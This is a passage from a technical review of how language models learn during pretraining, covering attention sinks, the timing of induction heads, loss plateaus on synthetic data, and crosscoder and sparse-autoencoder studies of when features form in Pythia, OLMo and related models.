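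Attention sinks are heads that put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. A head's attention has to add up to 1, so the head must put it somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, sinks became common much later than the first induction heads formed, although researchers sometimes treat the two changes as a single event. Half of all heads were sinks only after 11 times as many tokens as it took to form three induction heads in OLMo 1B, and 21 times as many in OLMoE.

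The size of this gap depends heavily on the thresholds. If the threshold for each event is a tenth of the heads, the gap in OLMoE shrinks to a factor of two, and in Pythia both events fall on the same checkpoint. OLMo 1B is the clearest evidence that the two events are separate, because its checkpoint at 52 billion tokens already had induction heads but no sink heads. These results come from a single training run of each of the three models.

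### Predicting when induction heads form

Induction heads formed after about 1 billion tokens in one model and several billion in others. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that much of this variation depends on how much text a model processes per training step. They trained GPT-2 models of 50 to 350 million parameters on web text, using 4 to 512 sequences per step and 4 to 2,048 tokens per sequence. They also included Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. They took induction heads to form when the best prefix-matching score began to rise.

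With B sequences per step and C tokens per sequence, their formula is

steps = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Multiplying by B · C gives the number of tokens:

tokens = 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

Doubling the batch size therefore makes induction heads form after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens, so neither steps nor tokens can be compared directly between models. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. Repeating six of the settings with two more seeds gave similar timings.

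Each Pythia training step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. With those values, the formula gives a start near step 390, or 820 million tokens. This agrees well with Xu's measurements, in which selectivity was near zero at step 256 and had begun to rise by step 512. The agreement is not an independent test of the formula, because Pythia was among the models that Aoyama and colleagues examined.

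The formula fails for the two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues. It predicts that induction heads start to form near step 1,400, but they started around step 8,500. That model has no MLPs, a much smaller vocabulary and a different way of encoding position, and any of these could change the constant in the formula. Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to affect when the heads start to form.

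Whether induction heads form depends on how often token pairs repeat in the training text. Models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, in which few pairs occur twice, never developed them. When Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch and sequence length fixed and chose texts with more repeated pairs, induction-head scores rose faster and higher but did not start rising significantly earlier.

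They then generated text from the bigram table of web text and controlled the frequency and reliability of repeats. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and reliability is how often the repeated token is followed by the same token as before. Across 60 models, reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not with the values swapped, even though the text contained just as many repeated pairs.

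In their last set of artificial texts, Aoyama and colleagues made each token independent of the one before, except in the imposed repeats. No induction heads formed, as measured by the prefix-matching score, even when the repeats were frequent and reliable. Other measures detected some induction-like behaviour in these models, so it remains uncertain whether a model needs token pairs to learn from before it can develop induction.

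## What do controlled experiments show about the cause of the order?

In natural text, the simplest patterns are usually the most common, so it is hard to tell whether a model learns them first because they are simple or because they are common. With artificial data, researchers can set the statistics, remove a pattern and retrain the model. They have used this to study why learning pauses between stages and what can change the order of learning.

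### Why a model can get stuck at a poor solution

A plateau is a period of training in which the loss barely falls even though better weights exist. It happens when the gradient is almost zero, which means that a small change to any one weight barely changes the loss.

Suppose a model of the toy text "the cat sat the cat ran" already predicts every token pair correctly and has a loss of 0.33 bits. To improve, it must learn which verb comes after "cat". One weight, a, controls how strongly it reads the last verb, and another, b, controls how strongly that information affects the scores. The correct verb then leads the other one by

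lead = a · b

If both weights are zero, changing only one of them leaves the lead at zero. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is therefore zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights, even though raising both to 1.41 would cut the loss to 0.06 bits.

If both weights start at 0.01, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is small because it is proportional to the other weight. With a learning rate of 0.06 and the loss in nats, both weights grow by about 1% per step at first. They reach 0.1 after 230 steps, but by then the loss has only fallen from 0.333 to 0.331 bits. The loss then drops suddenly, to 0.28 bits by step 400 and 0.06 by step 590, although the weights have been growing since the first step. Starting at 0.001 would lengthen the plateau by another 230 steps.

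### Counting tokens within a sequence

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small two-layer transformers on sequences with only two or three different tokens. Each sequence came from its own random table of token pairs, so memorising one table for the whole training set was useless. The model had to count pairs in the sequence it was reading. With k different tokens, the best estimate of the probability that j comes after i is

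(times j has followed i so far + 1) / (times any token has followed i so far + k)

In the sequence A B A A B A, for example, "B" follows "A" twice and "A" follows "A" once. The estimated probability that "B" comes next is therefore 3/5. A model that only counted single tokens would favour "A", because four of the six tokens are "A".

The transformers began by giving every token equal probability. They soon learned to predict from single-token counts, then improved very little for a long time. When they switched to counting pairs, the loss dropped quickly to almost the best possible value. One-layer transformers did not make this switch.

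These stages share their names with the stages in natural text but involve a different skill. A model in the usual bigram stage has stored pairs that are common across its training data. The models in this experiment instead counted pairs in the current sequence, using a form of the induction circuit. The experiment is therefore more relevant to how induction develops than to how models store token pairs early in training.

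Edelman and colleagues then tested whether counting single tokens is a necessary step. They generated sequences in which these counts predict the next token no better than an even guess. For example, if each of two tokens is followed by the other 90% of the time, both are equally common, but the next token is easy to predict from the current one. Models trained on such sequences learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. Single-token counting therefore seems to delay the better solution rather than helping models reach it.

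Making the tokens equally common may also have strengthened the correlation between neighbouring tokens, which could explain some of the faster learning. In a sequence built from two tokens, they are equally common only if each has the same chance of switching to the other. When that shared chance is drawn uniformly at random, the typical correlation between neighbours is 0.58, compared with 0.41 when the two chances are drawn independently.

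A simplified model suggests why the transformers count single tokens first. One set of its weights, corresponding to the first layer, controls how far back to look, and another, corresponding to the second layer, controls which tokens to match. Edelman and colleagues proved for the case of two tokens that the first training step pushes the second layer towards matching identical tokens. The same step pushes the first layer mostly towards the current token, although the solution needs the previous one. The weight on the previous token becomes the largest only at the second step. If the second layer is still almost uniform while the first layer favours the current token, the model counts single tokens.

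The calculation also predicts that the first layer will start to favour tokens three, five and seven places back, as well as the previous token, even though the solution doesn't need them. Some tables make tokens repeat and others make them alternate, but in both cases the token two places back tends to equal the current one, so only tokens an odd number of places back help to distinguish the two kinds of table. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in their transformers shortly before the second drop in loss, which is good evidence that the simplified model captures part of what happens in the full one.

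### Why shorter n-grams produce plateaus

In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) explain such plateaus for n-grams of any length. They prove that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, solutions that use shorter n-grams than the data require are near-stationary points, where the gradient is almost zero.

The proof starts from a general formula for the gradient:

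slope for a weight = average of [(model's probabilities − true probabilities) · (weight's effect on the log-probabilities)]

The product is summed over all possible next tokens. On the toy text, a model that uses only pairs gives "ran" a probability of 1/2 after "cat". This is 1/2 too low when "ran" is the right answer and 1/2 too high when "sat" is. If a weight's effect depends only on the current token, these errors push it equally in opposite directions, so its slope averages to zero.

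The same argument works for longer contexts. The gradient is zero if the model gives the correct average next-token probabilities given the last few tokens and the effect of every weight depends only on those tokens. Varre and colleagues constructed weights that meet both conditions. Each first-layer head fetches one earlier token, and the second layer finds earlier places with the same run of tokens and averages what came next. Switching off the heads that fetch more distant tokens turns this into a shorter n-gram predictor. The second layer does not use the output of those heads, and their output is zero, so the gradient is zero for both, just as it is for a and b when both are zero.

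The gradient vanishes completely only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. Varre and colleagues' experiment was far from this limit. It used sequences of 32 tokens and a vocabulary of five. In each sequence, the next token depended on the previous two according to a new random table. There are 25 possible pairs of preceding tokens, so each pair occurred only about once per sequence.

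The loss still had clear plateaus during 16,384 steps of training with Adam. Both first-layer heads initially spread their attention evenly. On a later plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the model behaved like a bigram predictor. One head then switched to the token two places back, which gave the model the information it needed for trigrams.

The theorem explains why a model would pause at the bigram solution, but not why it reaches that solution first. Under certain assumptions, a solution that uses only the token two places back is also near-stationary, and in these random tables that token is on average as informative as the nearer one. The theorem also doesn't determine how long a plateau lasts, because that depends on how training moves away from it.

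### Heads compete for the strongest pattern

In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) varied how strongly different parts of the context affect the next token. In their main experiment, the next token depended on the previous 12, divided into three groups of four, each with its own strength of effect. The rules were the same for every sequence, so the model could store them in its weights, as it can with common patterns in natural text.

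One experiment used transformers with one layer and three heads. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the strongest group of tokens. By step 300, one head had switched to the next strongest group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. The transformers' predictions changed in the same order. They were closest first to those of a model that could see only the last 4 tokens, then to those of one that could see 8, and finally to those of one that could see all 12.

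When the groups had equal strength, the model learned them in two stages instead of three, first a random one of the groups and then the other two together. All three groups require the same kind of computation, so differences in complexity can't explain why the model otherwise learns them one at a time.

In the main experiment by Yüksel and colleagues, the strongest group was also the nearest. Distance is probably not the cause of the order, because it plays no role in their mathematical analysis, where heads with nearly equal starting weights all move towards the strongest pattern wherever it is. When they reversed the order of importance in further experiments, the heads again competed for the same pattern before they specialised.

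Small differences between the heads allow them to separate. When the starting weights were exactly equal, the heads stayed together, and the model never learned more than the strongest pattern. When one head starts to move to another group, it still attends partly to the old one, and the output from that attention is now wrong. The other heads learn to cancel this error until the move is complete.

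The amount of data also affects how many stages a model completes. With 600 training samples, the model attended to the two strongest groups and gave the third very little weight. A model may therefore never learn the weaker patterns if it has too little data.

### Stored pairs and pairs from context

Real text contains both pairs that are common everywhere and pairs that matter only in one document. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, combined the two in artificial text. They generated sequences of 65 different characters from a table of character pairs in Shakespeare, except after a few trigger characters. For each sequence, they picked one character at random to follow each trigger every time. "T" might always precede "s" in one sequence and "k" in the next.

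When the triggers stayed the same throughout training, a two-layer transformer predicted the character after a trigger with over 99% accuracy once the pair had appeared in the sequence, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer. When the triggers varied between sequences, the two-layer model reached 95%. In that case, its induction head responded to every repeated character, so the model had two candidate predictions, the copied character and the one its stored table made most likely. It often predicted the copied character when the table gave that character a low probability.

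Bietti and colleagues trained a simplified model with frozen random embeddings to see the order of learning more clearly. It learned the stored pairs first and the induction circuit later. Within the circuit, the weights closest to the output learned first and the attention weights later, as in the theory of Im and colleagues.

This appears to contradict the result from Hoogland and colleagues' natural-text model, in which previous-token heads in the first layer strengthened before induction heads in the second. A likely reason for the difference is that in natural text a previous-token head is useful by itself, for example to complete words and common three-token phrases. In the Shakespeare task, the previous character helps only as part of the induction circuit. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

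Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, calculated how long the plateau before induction should last. Their model had to learn two rules at once. A fixed rule copies the token two places before the current one, and an induction rule copies what followed earlier matches of the current token. To make the calculation possible, they used random numbers as tokens and finished training the first layer before starting the second. The second layer therefore had the output of a previous-token head from the start of its training.

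The model still learned the fixed rule first. It removed at least 99% of the error on that rule while at least 99% of the error on the induction rule remained. The plateau that followed had a length roughly proportional to

(1 + α)² · L · log(1/σ) / w²

Here α is the weight of the fixed rule relative to the induction rule, L is the sequence length, σ is the size of the starting weights, and w is how sharply the induction rule picks out matching tokens.

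The formula combines two causes of delay. First, the match between tokens depends on a product of two small weights, like a · b in the toy example, which produces the factor log(1/σ). The fixed rule depends on a single position weight, which can change quickly from the start. Second, the induction rule accounts for only a small part of the total error, which produces the factor (1 + α)² · L. Raising α from 1 to 3 makes the plateau about four times as long, while reducing the starting weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles it. The formula doesn't apply when α is close to zero, so it can't show whether the model would learn a dominant induction rule first.

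### Are simple patterns first because they are simple?

Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that training has no preference for simplicity, but favours frequent patterns, many of which may happen to be simple in natural data. This could also explain why neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones, which researchers usually treat as a separate bias.

Counting occurrences can't fully separate the two explanations, because a long phrase like "the cat sat" can't occur more often than its parts, such as "the cat". But researchers can change how much a pattern helps with prediction, which determines the training signal.

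The results of Edelman and colleagues and of Yüksel and colleagues both favour an explanation based on this signal. In the data where single-token counts were not useful, counting single tokens was as simple as before, but the model skipped the long single-token plateau because counting them no longer helped. In the task with three groups, the model learned equally complex patterns in order of strength.

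Neither result rules out a role for simplicity. In the formula of Wang, Yu and colleagues, a rule that depends on a product of small weights takes longer to learn, and this delay shrinks but doesn't disappear when the rule accounts for a larger share of the error. Yao and colleagues found that simple statistics shaped a network's embeddings first even when those statistics were useless for the task. The evidence therefore best supports the view that the order depends on both the strength of a pattern's signal and the number of weights that must change together to use it.

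A more decisive test would keep a simple pattern useful while making a complex one even more useful, and check which one the model learns first. None of these experiments compares stored token pairs with wider context in this way.

Long-range patterns can also have a weak signal even when all sequences are equally common. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) generated text from a random grammar, a set of rules for expanding symbols into strings of other symbols. In one of their grammars, a starting symbol expands into two symbols, then four, then eight tokens. All the strings it can produce are equally likely, but two tokens are more weakly correlated when the symbol they share is further back in the expansion.

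A model with limited data can't distinguish weak correlations from chance. If there are v symbols at each level and m ways to expand each symbol, the number of strings needed to detect a correlation at level ℓ is roughly proportional to

v · m^(2ℓ−1)

With m = 8, each further level takes 64 times as many strings. When Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers to predict the last token, the loss dropped in steps as they increased the amount of training data, at about the predicted amounts. The steps appear across finished models trained on different amounts of data, rather than within one training run. But they give a reason for models to learn wider context later, regardless of how complicated that context is to use. On Shakespeare and Wikipedia text, the point at which more data stopped helping also depended on how much context the model could see.

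Removing simple correlations can also make learning harder. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) cites a result by Cagnetta and colleagues for classification with the same type of grammar. When they chose the rules so that short strings no longer correlated with the right answer, learning became practically impossible for long inputs. Normally, a network can use these correlations to discover which strings come from the same hidden symbol, and then repeat the process one level up. In the task of Edelman and colleagues, the simple statistic is a distraction instead, because counting single tokens provides nothing the network needs for counting pairs.

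### Experiments that seem to show a different order

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, found that small transformers learned the most general patterns first and the most specific ones last. In their artificial language, every sentence has a token from each of four classes, M, N, P and Q, in that order. Each class has 40 tokens. P and Q each divide into two halves of 20, and each half into two groups of 10. A token from one group of P can be followed only by a token from the matching group of Q.

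In one model followed for 150,000 steps, the embeddings separated P from Q by step 24,000, but not the subdivisions within each. The halves had separated by step 69,000 and the groups of 10 by step 134,000. The predictions of 100 further models developed in the same order. At step 15,000, one of these models ranked all 40 Q tokens above everything else after a P token, but mixed the four groups together. It gave some pairs that never occurred in training a higher probability than pairs that did. The general-to-specific order also appeared in six versions of the language with different class orders.

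This is consistent with the finding that models learn token pairs before wider context, because every level of this language involves only token pairs. The current P token alone determines which 10 Q tokens can come next. "Global" here refers to a broad class of tokens, not a long stretch of text. The experiment shows that a model can learn the pair table from coarse to fine.

It also doesn't separate simplicity from frequency. The rule that Q follows P holds in every sentence, while each rule for a group of 10 applies to only a quarter of them. The broad rule also reduces the loss at the Q position the most, from about 7.4 bits, the loss of an even guess over the whole vocabulary, to 5.3 bits. Each finer division saves one more bit.

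The size of the models may also matter. These transformers had one layer, one head and only four numbers per token, which forces tokens to share most of what the model learns. A model with a separate score for every pair wouldn't mix up the groups, because its first step would lower the scores of pairs that never occur. The experiments did not test whether wider models generalise as broadly.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott further conclude that language models can't learn how word pieces form words before they learn grammar. Their experiment doesn't support this, because its artificial language has no word pieces. The conclusion also fits poorly with the results of Hoogland and colleagues, whose model learned to complete common words early in training.

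*Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2026) reports a different exception, involving subgrammars, which are smaller grammars contained in a larger one. In a grammar for arithmetic, for example, the rules for what can stand inside a pair of brackets could form a subgrammar. Small transformers improved on all the subgrammars in parallel, rather than mastering the simple ones before the full grammar.

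Schulz and colleagues also proved that a model's excess loss, measured as KL divergence from the true probabilities, is a sum of contributions from the subgrammars. A model could reduce these contributions one at a time or in parallel. They show that it learns the subgrammars in parallel if a training step that improves it on one subgrammar never makes it worse on another. They suspect that their models meet this condition because the grammars are tiny compared with the models, but they did not test this.

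A model could learn subgrammars in parallel and still learn token pairs first. Each subgrammar contains both pairs and longer patterns, so a model could learn the pairs in all of them before the longer patterns, and the loss on every subgrammar would fall throughout. Schulz and colleagues did not compare their models with n-gram predictors, so their experiment can't show whether this happened.

The contrast with Cagnetta and Wyart is harder to resolve. Their grammars produce only strings of fixed length, their models predict only the last token, and their steps appear as the amount of data grows. Schulz and colleagues used grammars with recursion, in which a symbol can expand into a string that contains the same symbol, and measured the loss on whole strings during training. Averaging the loss over many positions could hide steps that occur at different times. Schulz and colleagues leave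 combining the two approaches to future work.

Schulz and colleagues also trained models on one subgrammar before the full grammar. This sometimes gave two-layer transformers a lower final loss, even though they spent less time on the full grammar. Four-layer transformers showed no such improvement. In both sizes, attention-layer activations were more similar across random seeds when models started on the subgrammar than when they trained on the full grammar throughout. The order of the data can therefore have effects that persist through later training.

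A model that learns subgrammars in parallel may still not learn every level of nesting equally well. On a simple language of nested brackets, a small transformer with a very low average loss predicted accurately after long sequences with little nesting. Its errors grew with deeper nesting, even though the correct next-token probabilities were the same in both cases. Deeply nested strings are rare in the training data, so they contribute little to the average loss.

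## In what order do individual features appear?

Researchers studying a model trained on natural text first have to find out which features it has, because they didn't choose the patterns in the data as they would for an artificial task. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of the model's vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and researchers work out its meaning from the text on which it is most active.

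A sparse autoencoder is normally trained on one checkpoint. Two autoencoders number their features differently and may divide them up differently, so it is hard to tell which feature at step 10,000 corresponds to a given one at step 1,000. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single set of features for many checkpoints.

### How a crosscoder follows a feature

Ge and colleagues run the same text through every checkpoint and collect the vectors from one layer. For each token, the crosscoder combines the vectors from all checkpoints into one list of activations, f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. From this list it rebuilds each checkpoint's vector separately:

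rebuilt vector at checkpoint t = Σ fᵢ · dᵢ(t) + constant(t)

Feature i has the same activation fᵢ at every checkpoint, but a different decoder vector dᵢ(t) at each one. The decoder vector is the direction that stands for the feature in that checkpoint's layer. Training the crosscoder minimises

loss = Σ |true vector − rebuilt vector|² + λ · Σ Ω(fᵢ · length of dᵢ(t))

The first sum runs over checkpoints, and the second over checkpoints and features. Ω rises from zero and then levels off, so the second term roughly counts how many features the crosscoder uses.

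In the toy text "the cat sat the cat ran", a feature could activate at 1 on every "cat" where the most recent verb was "sat", and at 0 everywhere else. Suppose an early checkpoint has the same vector at every "cat", while a later checkpoint adds a vector of length 2 when the most recent verb was "sat". The crosscoder can rebuild the vectors at both checkpoints with a decoder length of 0 for the early one and 2 for the later one. A length of 0.5 at the early checkpoint would add 0.25 to the squared error and increase the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. The length of a feature's decoder vector therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

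Only the shape of this curve is meaningful. Doubling a feature's activations and halving all its decoder vectors would leave the loss unchanged, so the lengths of different features' decoder vectors can't be compared directly. Ge and colleagues divide each curve by its highest value.

They also checked the measure by training a linear probe at each checkpoint of Pythia-160M to predict from the model's vector whether a feature was active. Longer decoder vectors went with smaller probe errors, with an average correlation of −0.87. Decoder length therefore indicates how easily a feature can be read from the model, but not whether the model uses it.

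### Most features start near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. The largest dictionary had 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one.

Some features exist before training starts, and these respond to single tokens, such as "vocal". A random network can have them because the embedding gives every token its own random vector, which the residual stream carries to later layers. Random vectors with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the tokens are easy to tell apart. These features weaken suddenly around step 128, recover and then fade slowly. They are the majority of features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M.

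Most other features begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at very different times. Some appear abruptly and others gradually. Feature directions also turn sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. They then change more slowly, and at the end of training they still resemble the directions from just after the turn. The timing is approximate because the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000.

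Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out three types of feature in Pythia-6.9B. A previous-token feature responds to many different tokens, but nearly always when they follow the same token. An induction feature responds to the second "A" in a sequence like "A B … A B", but not to the first. A context-sensitive feature is active on many tokens within a few kinds of text.

| Type | Number found | Main period of formation (steps) |
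|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 230 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Induction | 827 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Context-sensitive | 822 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

This order is consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads. But the three types together make up less than 6% of the dictionary, so the table doesn't describe a typical feature.

Induction features appear surprisingly late compared with induction heads. Xu's measurements suggest that induction heads in Pythia 1B formed between steps 512 and 1,000, and Aoyama and colleagues found that model size made no significant difference to their timing. The features may appear later because a single head can copy any token, whereas each feature may cover only some cases, and the model may keep adding features long after the head has formed.

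Some late features may be new versions of old ones. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three dictionary entries that respond to long repeated passages, each present only during its own part of training. At any checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one such entry was active. Over the whole run, the smallest dictionary had three of these entries and the largest had eight. A feature that appears late may therefore be a refinement of an earlier one, and the number of features that seem new depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Ge and colleagues say that this splitting of one feature across several entries is rare and mostly affects features that are active very often.

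To test whether complex features come later, researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 random features that formed during training, from 1 for a single word to 5 for a rich theme across varied contexts. The correlation between a feature's score and the step at which it peaked was 0.31. The scores therefore account for only about a tenth of the variation in timing, so many simple features peak late and many complex ones peak early.

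### What changes before step 1,000?

The loss falls fastest before most of these features exist. Ge and colleagues therefore propose that training has two phases. In the first, the statistical phase, the model learns the frequencies of words and word pairs (unigrams and bigrams) without forming distinct features. In the second, it forms features that lower the loss further. In both Pythia models, they found that the predictions quickly approached the unigram and bigram distributions, and the loss approached the lowest values possible with those statistics alone.

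They also measured how much room each feature has in the layer:

room for feature i = |dᵢ|² / Σⱼ (component of dⱼ along dᵢ)²

A feature at right angles to all others scores 1, and two equally strong features that share one direction score 1/2 each. The sum of these scores fell at first and then rose around step 1,000, reaching about 70% of the layer's dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model first compresses the features it had at the start and then uses the space this frees for new ones.

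The evidence for an early statistical phase is good, but it doesn't show that the model learns those statistics without features. To predict from token pairs, a model has to represent the current token, and the single-token features present from the start already do that. Chang and Bergen got good bigram predictions from trained embeddings even when the layers between them were random. A model can therefore learn many pairs by changing its first and last matrices, and a crosscoder on a middle layer could easily miss this.

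He and colleagues fitted a dictionary to the weights of one of those matrices, the unembedding, instead of to activations on text. Each token's row gets one set of feature activations for all checkpoints, and each feature again has a separate decoder vector per checkpoint. A feature in this dictionary is a group of tokens whose scores rise and fall together.

In Pythia-160M, Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, the unembedding's features changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600. He and colleagues combined six measures of change, including how fast features strengthened or weakened and how far their directions turned, to find when all six were high. A simpler measure that uses no dictionary peaked slightly earlier, between steps 128 and 512. In OLMo 2 7B, the combined measure peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but this could be due to chance.

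The rows also came to reflect word categories during this time. He and colleagues took 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each category, they trained a probe to recognise its words from their rows in Pythia-160M. Median accuracy rose from 50% (chance) before training to 87% at the end. All 35 categories were recognisable by step 1,000, and accuracy for 33 of them improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. By step 512, the probes for 33 categories did better than nearly all control probes for random groups of tokens with similar frequency, length and spelling.

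General categories therefore appear in the unembedding during what Ge and colleagues call the statistical phase. This fits the theory of Im and colleagues, in which token pairs alone are enough to group words, such as animal names, that tend to follow the same words.

Pythia's learning rate also rises gradually until step 1,430, and this warm-up could explain the timing. To test this, He and colleagues halved the warm-up in one of their 31-million-parameter models, and the typical feature of the unembedding still peaked at step 64. The peak did move when they changed how fast the unembedding learned. It came at step 128 at a quarter of the normal speed and at step 32 at four times the normal speed. The warm-up is therefore probably not the main cause of the timing in the unembedding, but the test didn't examine the middle layers.

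### From particular tokens to grammatical categories

The crosscoder results so far show when features are present. To find which ones affect predictions, Ge and colleagues estimated each feature's contribution in Pythia-160M by multiplying its activation by the slope of the model's score with respect to that activation. They then either removed the features with the largest contributions or kept only those.

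One test used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb has to agree with a noun further back. Features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark the phrase between subject and verb, or the end of that phrase, appeared later, and which of these was most important changed during training.

Removing a few dozen features greatly reduced performance on such sentences and on repeated random tokens, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. In a harder task, the model had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top features hurt performance there too, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

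In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) compared features by their effect on the model's predictions. They trained crosscoders on three checkpoints at a time, choosing checkpoints between which the model's vectors or its accuracy on verb agreement had changed markedly. In Pythia 1B, accuracy on verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion.

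For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the gap between the correct and the wrong verb. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total for all three:

share at checkpoint t = |effect at t| / Σ |effect at each checkpoint|

The table gives these shares for some of the features in Pythia 1B.

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
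|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, verb agreement depended more on features for particular tokens and word endings, and later more on features for whole grammatical classes. One billion tokens is about step 500 in Pythia, before most of the features in Ge and colleagues' crosscoders had formed, so the two studies agree on this point. New features continued to gain influence between 4 and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy hardly changed. Bayazit and colleagues saw a similar but slower shift in OLMo 1B.

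The shares ignore whether a feature helps or hurts, so a feature that favours the wrong verb early in training and the correct one later would look equally useful at both times. They are also relative, so a feature with a small effect at every checkpoint can have the same shares as an important one. To limit this problem, Bayazit and colleagues labelled only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. The labels are partly subjective, and features from very early checkpoints were often hard to interpret.

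### Two languages in one model

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) found a similar order without focusing on any one task. They studied a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained mainly on English and Japanese, and fitted a separate sparse autoencoder to each of six checkpoints between step 10 and step 988,240.

At the first checkpoints, most features were active on seemingly random fragments in both languages. By the middle of training, more features responded to only one language, and often to one token, such as " known" or the Japanese word for "equipment". At the end, more features responded to the same idea in both languages, such as the definition of a term or the smell and colour of a substance.

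The language results are more reliable than those on meaning. An automatic rule sorted all 32,768 features at each checkpoint by language. The researchers judged by hand whether features stood for tokens or concepts, and checked only 100 per checkpoint. Most checkpoints are also a factor of ten apart. The study can therefore show that concept features became more common after step 10,000, but not when they first appeared.

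The random-looking early features seem to conflict with the clear single-token features that Ge and colleagues found at step 0. The difference may come from the method. A crosscoder computes its activations from all checkpoints together, so a feature that is clear at a late checkpoint can make a faint version detectable at an early one. An autoencoder trained only on step 10 uses activations from that checkpoint alone, so it can't detect faint features this way.

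Bayazit and colleagues also examined a multilingual model, BLOOM 1B. Some features, such as those for main verbs, were at first specific to English. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared slightly fewer important features at 55 billion training tokens than at 6 billion, but many more by 341 billion. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets. Grammatical features therefore may not all merge across languages, at least in the middle layer of a model this small.

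### What a feature responds to, and where it points

A crosscoder can't directly show a feature changing what it responds to, because it uses the same activations for every checkpoint. If a feature gradually expands from English to several languages, the change shows up as one entry fading while another grows. Separate autoencoders don't have this restriction, but researchers have to match their features afterwards.

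Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, tracked individual features across seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They treated two features at successive checkpoints as the same if their activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. They then selected the broad, long-lasting features that remained stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0, which left 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one.

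Of these features, 73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were present by step 1,000. Roughly a third were already weakly active before training. At step 1,000, the features already responded to nearly the same inputs as at the end of training, but their decoder directions had almost nothing in common with the final ones and changed throughout the rest of training. Stecher and colleagues conclude that a feature's function settles before its direction, which determines how the feature influences later layers and the output.

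Part of this result follows from the way features were chosen. To count as long-lasting, a feature had to keep a similar pattern of activity from one checkpoint to the next, but its direction could change freely. If a feature kept its direction but changed what it responded to, this method counted it as one feature disappearing and another appearing. A fairer comparison would follow those features too.

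A feature's direction can also change without changing its effect. If all the vectors in a layer rotate and the later layers rotate with them, every direction changes but the predictions stay the same. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the final decoder directions with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model, slightly more than the 0.90 nats from removing the features altogether. The old directions therefore don't work in the finished model, but they may have worked well at step 1,000, when the later layers were different.

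The long-lasting features also differ in importance. In Pythia-160M, removing the 19 that were hardest to interpret raised the loss by 0.91 nats. Many of these 19 respond to broken characters or to fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. Removing the other 32, which include clear features for word endings and sentence openings such as "However", raised the loss by only 0.001 nats. The early features the model depended on most were therefore mostly not recognisable concepts.

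### How much of the order comes from the method?

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows that a dictionary can contain plausible features even if the model has learned nothing. Such metrics usually test how well a short description predicts where a feature is active. A good score therefore doesn't show that training produced the feature.

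This matters most for the claim that features for particular tokens come first. The residual stream contains the current token's identity from the start, so part of this order comes from the network's design rather than from learning. Ge and colleagues partly avoid the problem because they rate the complexity only of features that formed during training. Bayazit and colleagues also reduce it somewhat, because they test whether a feature affects the choice of verb and not just whether it has a sensible description.

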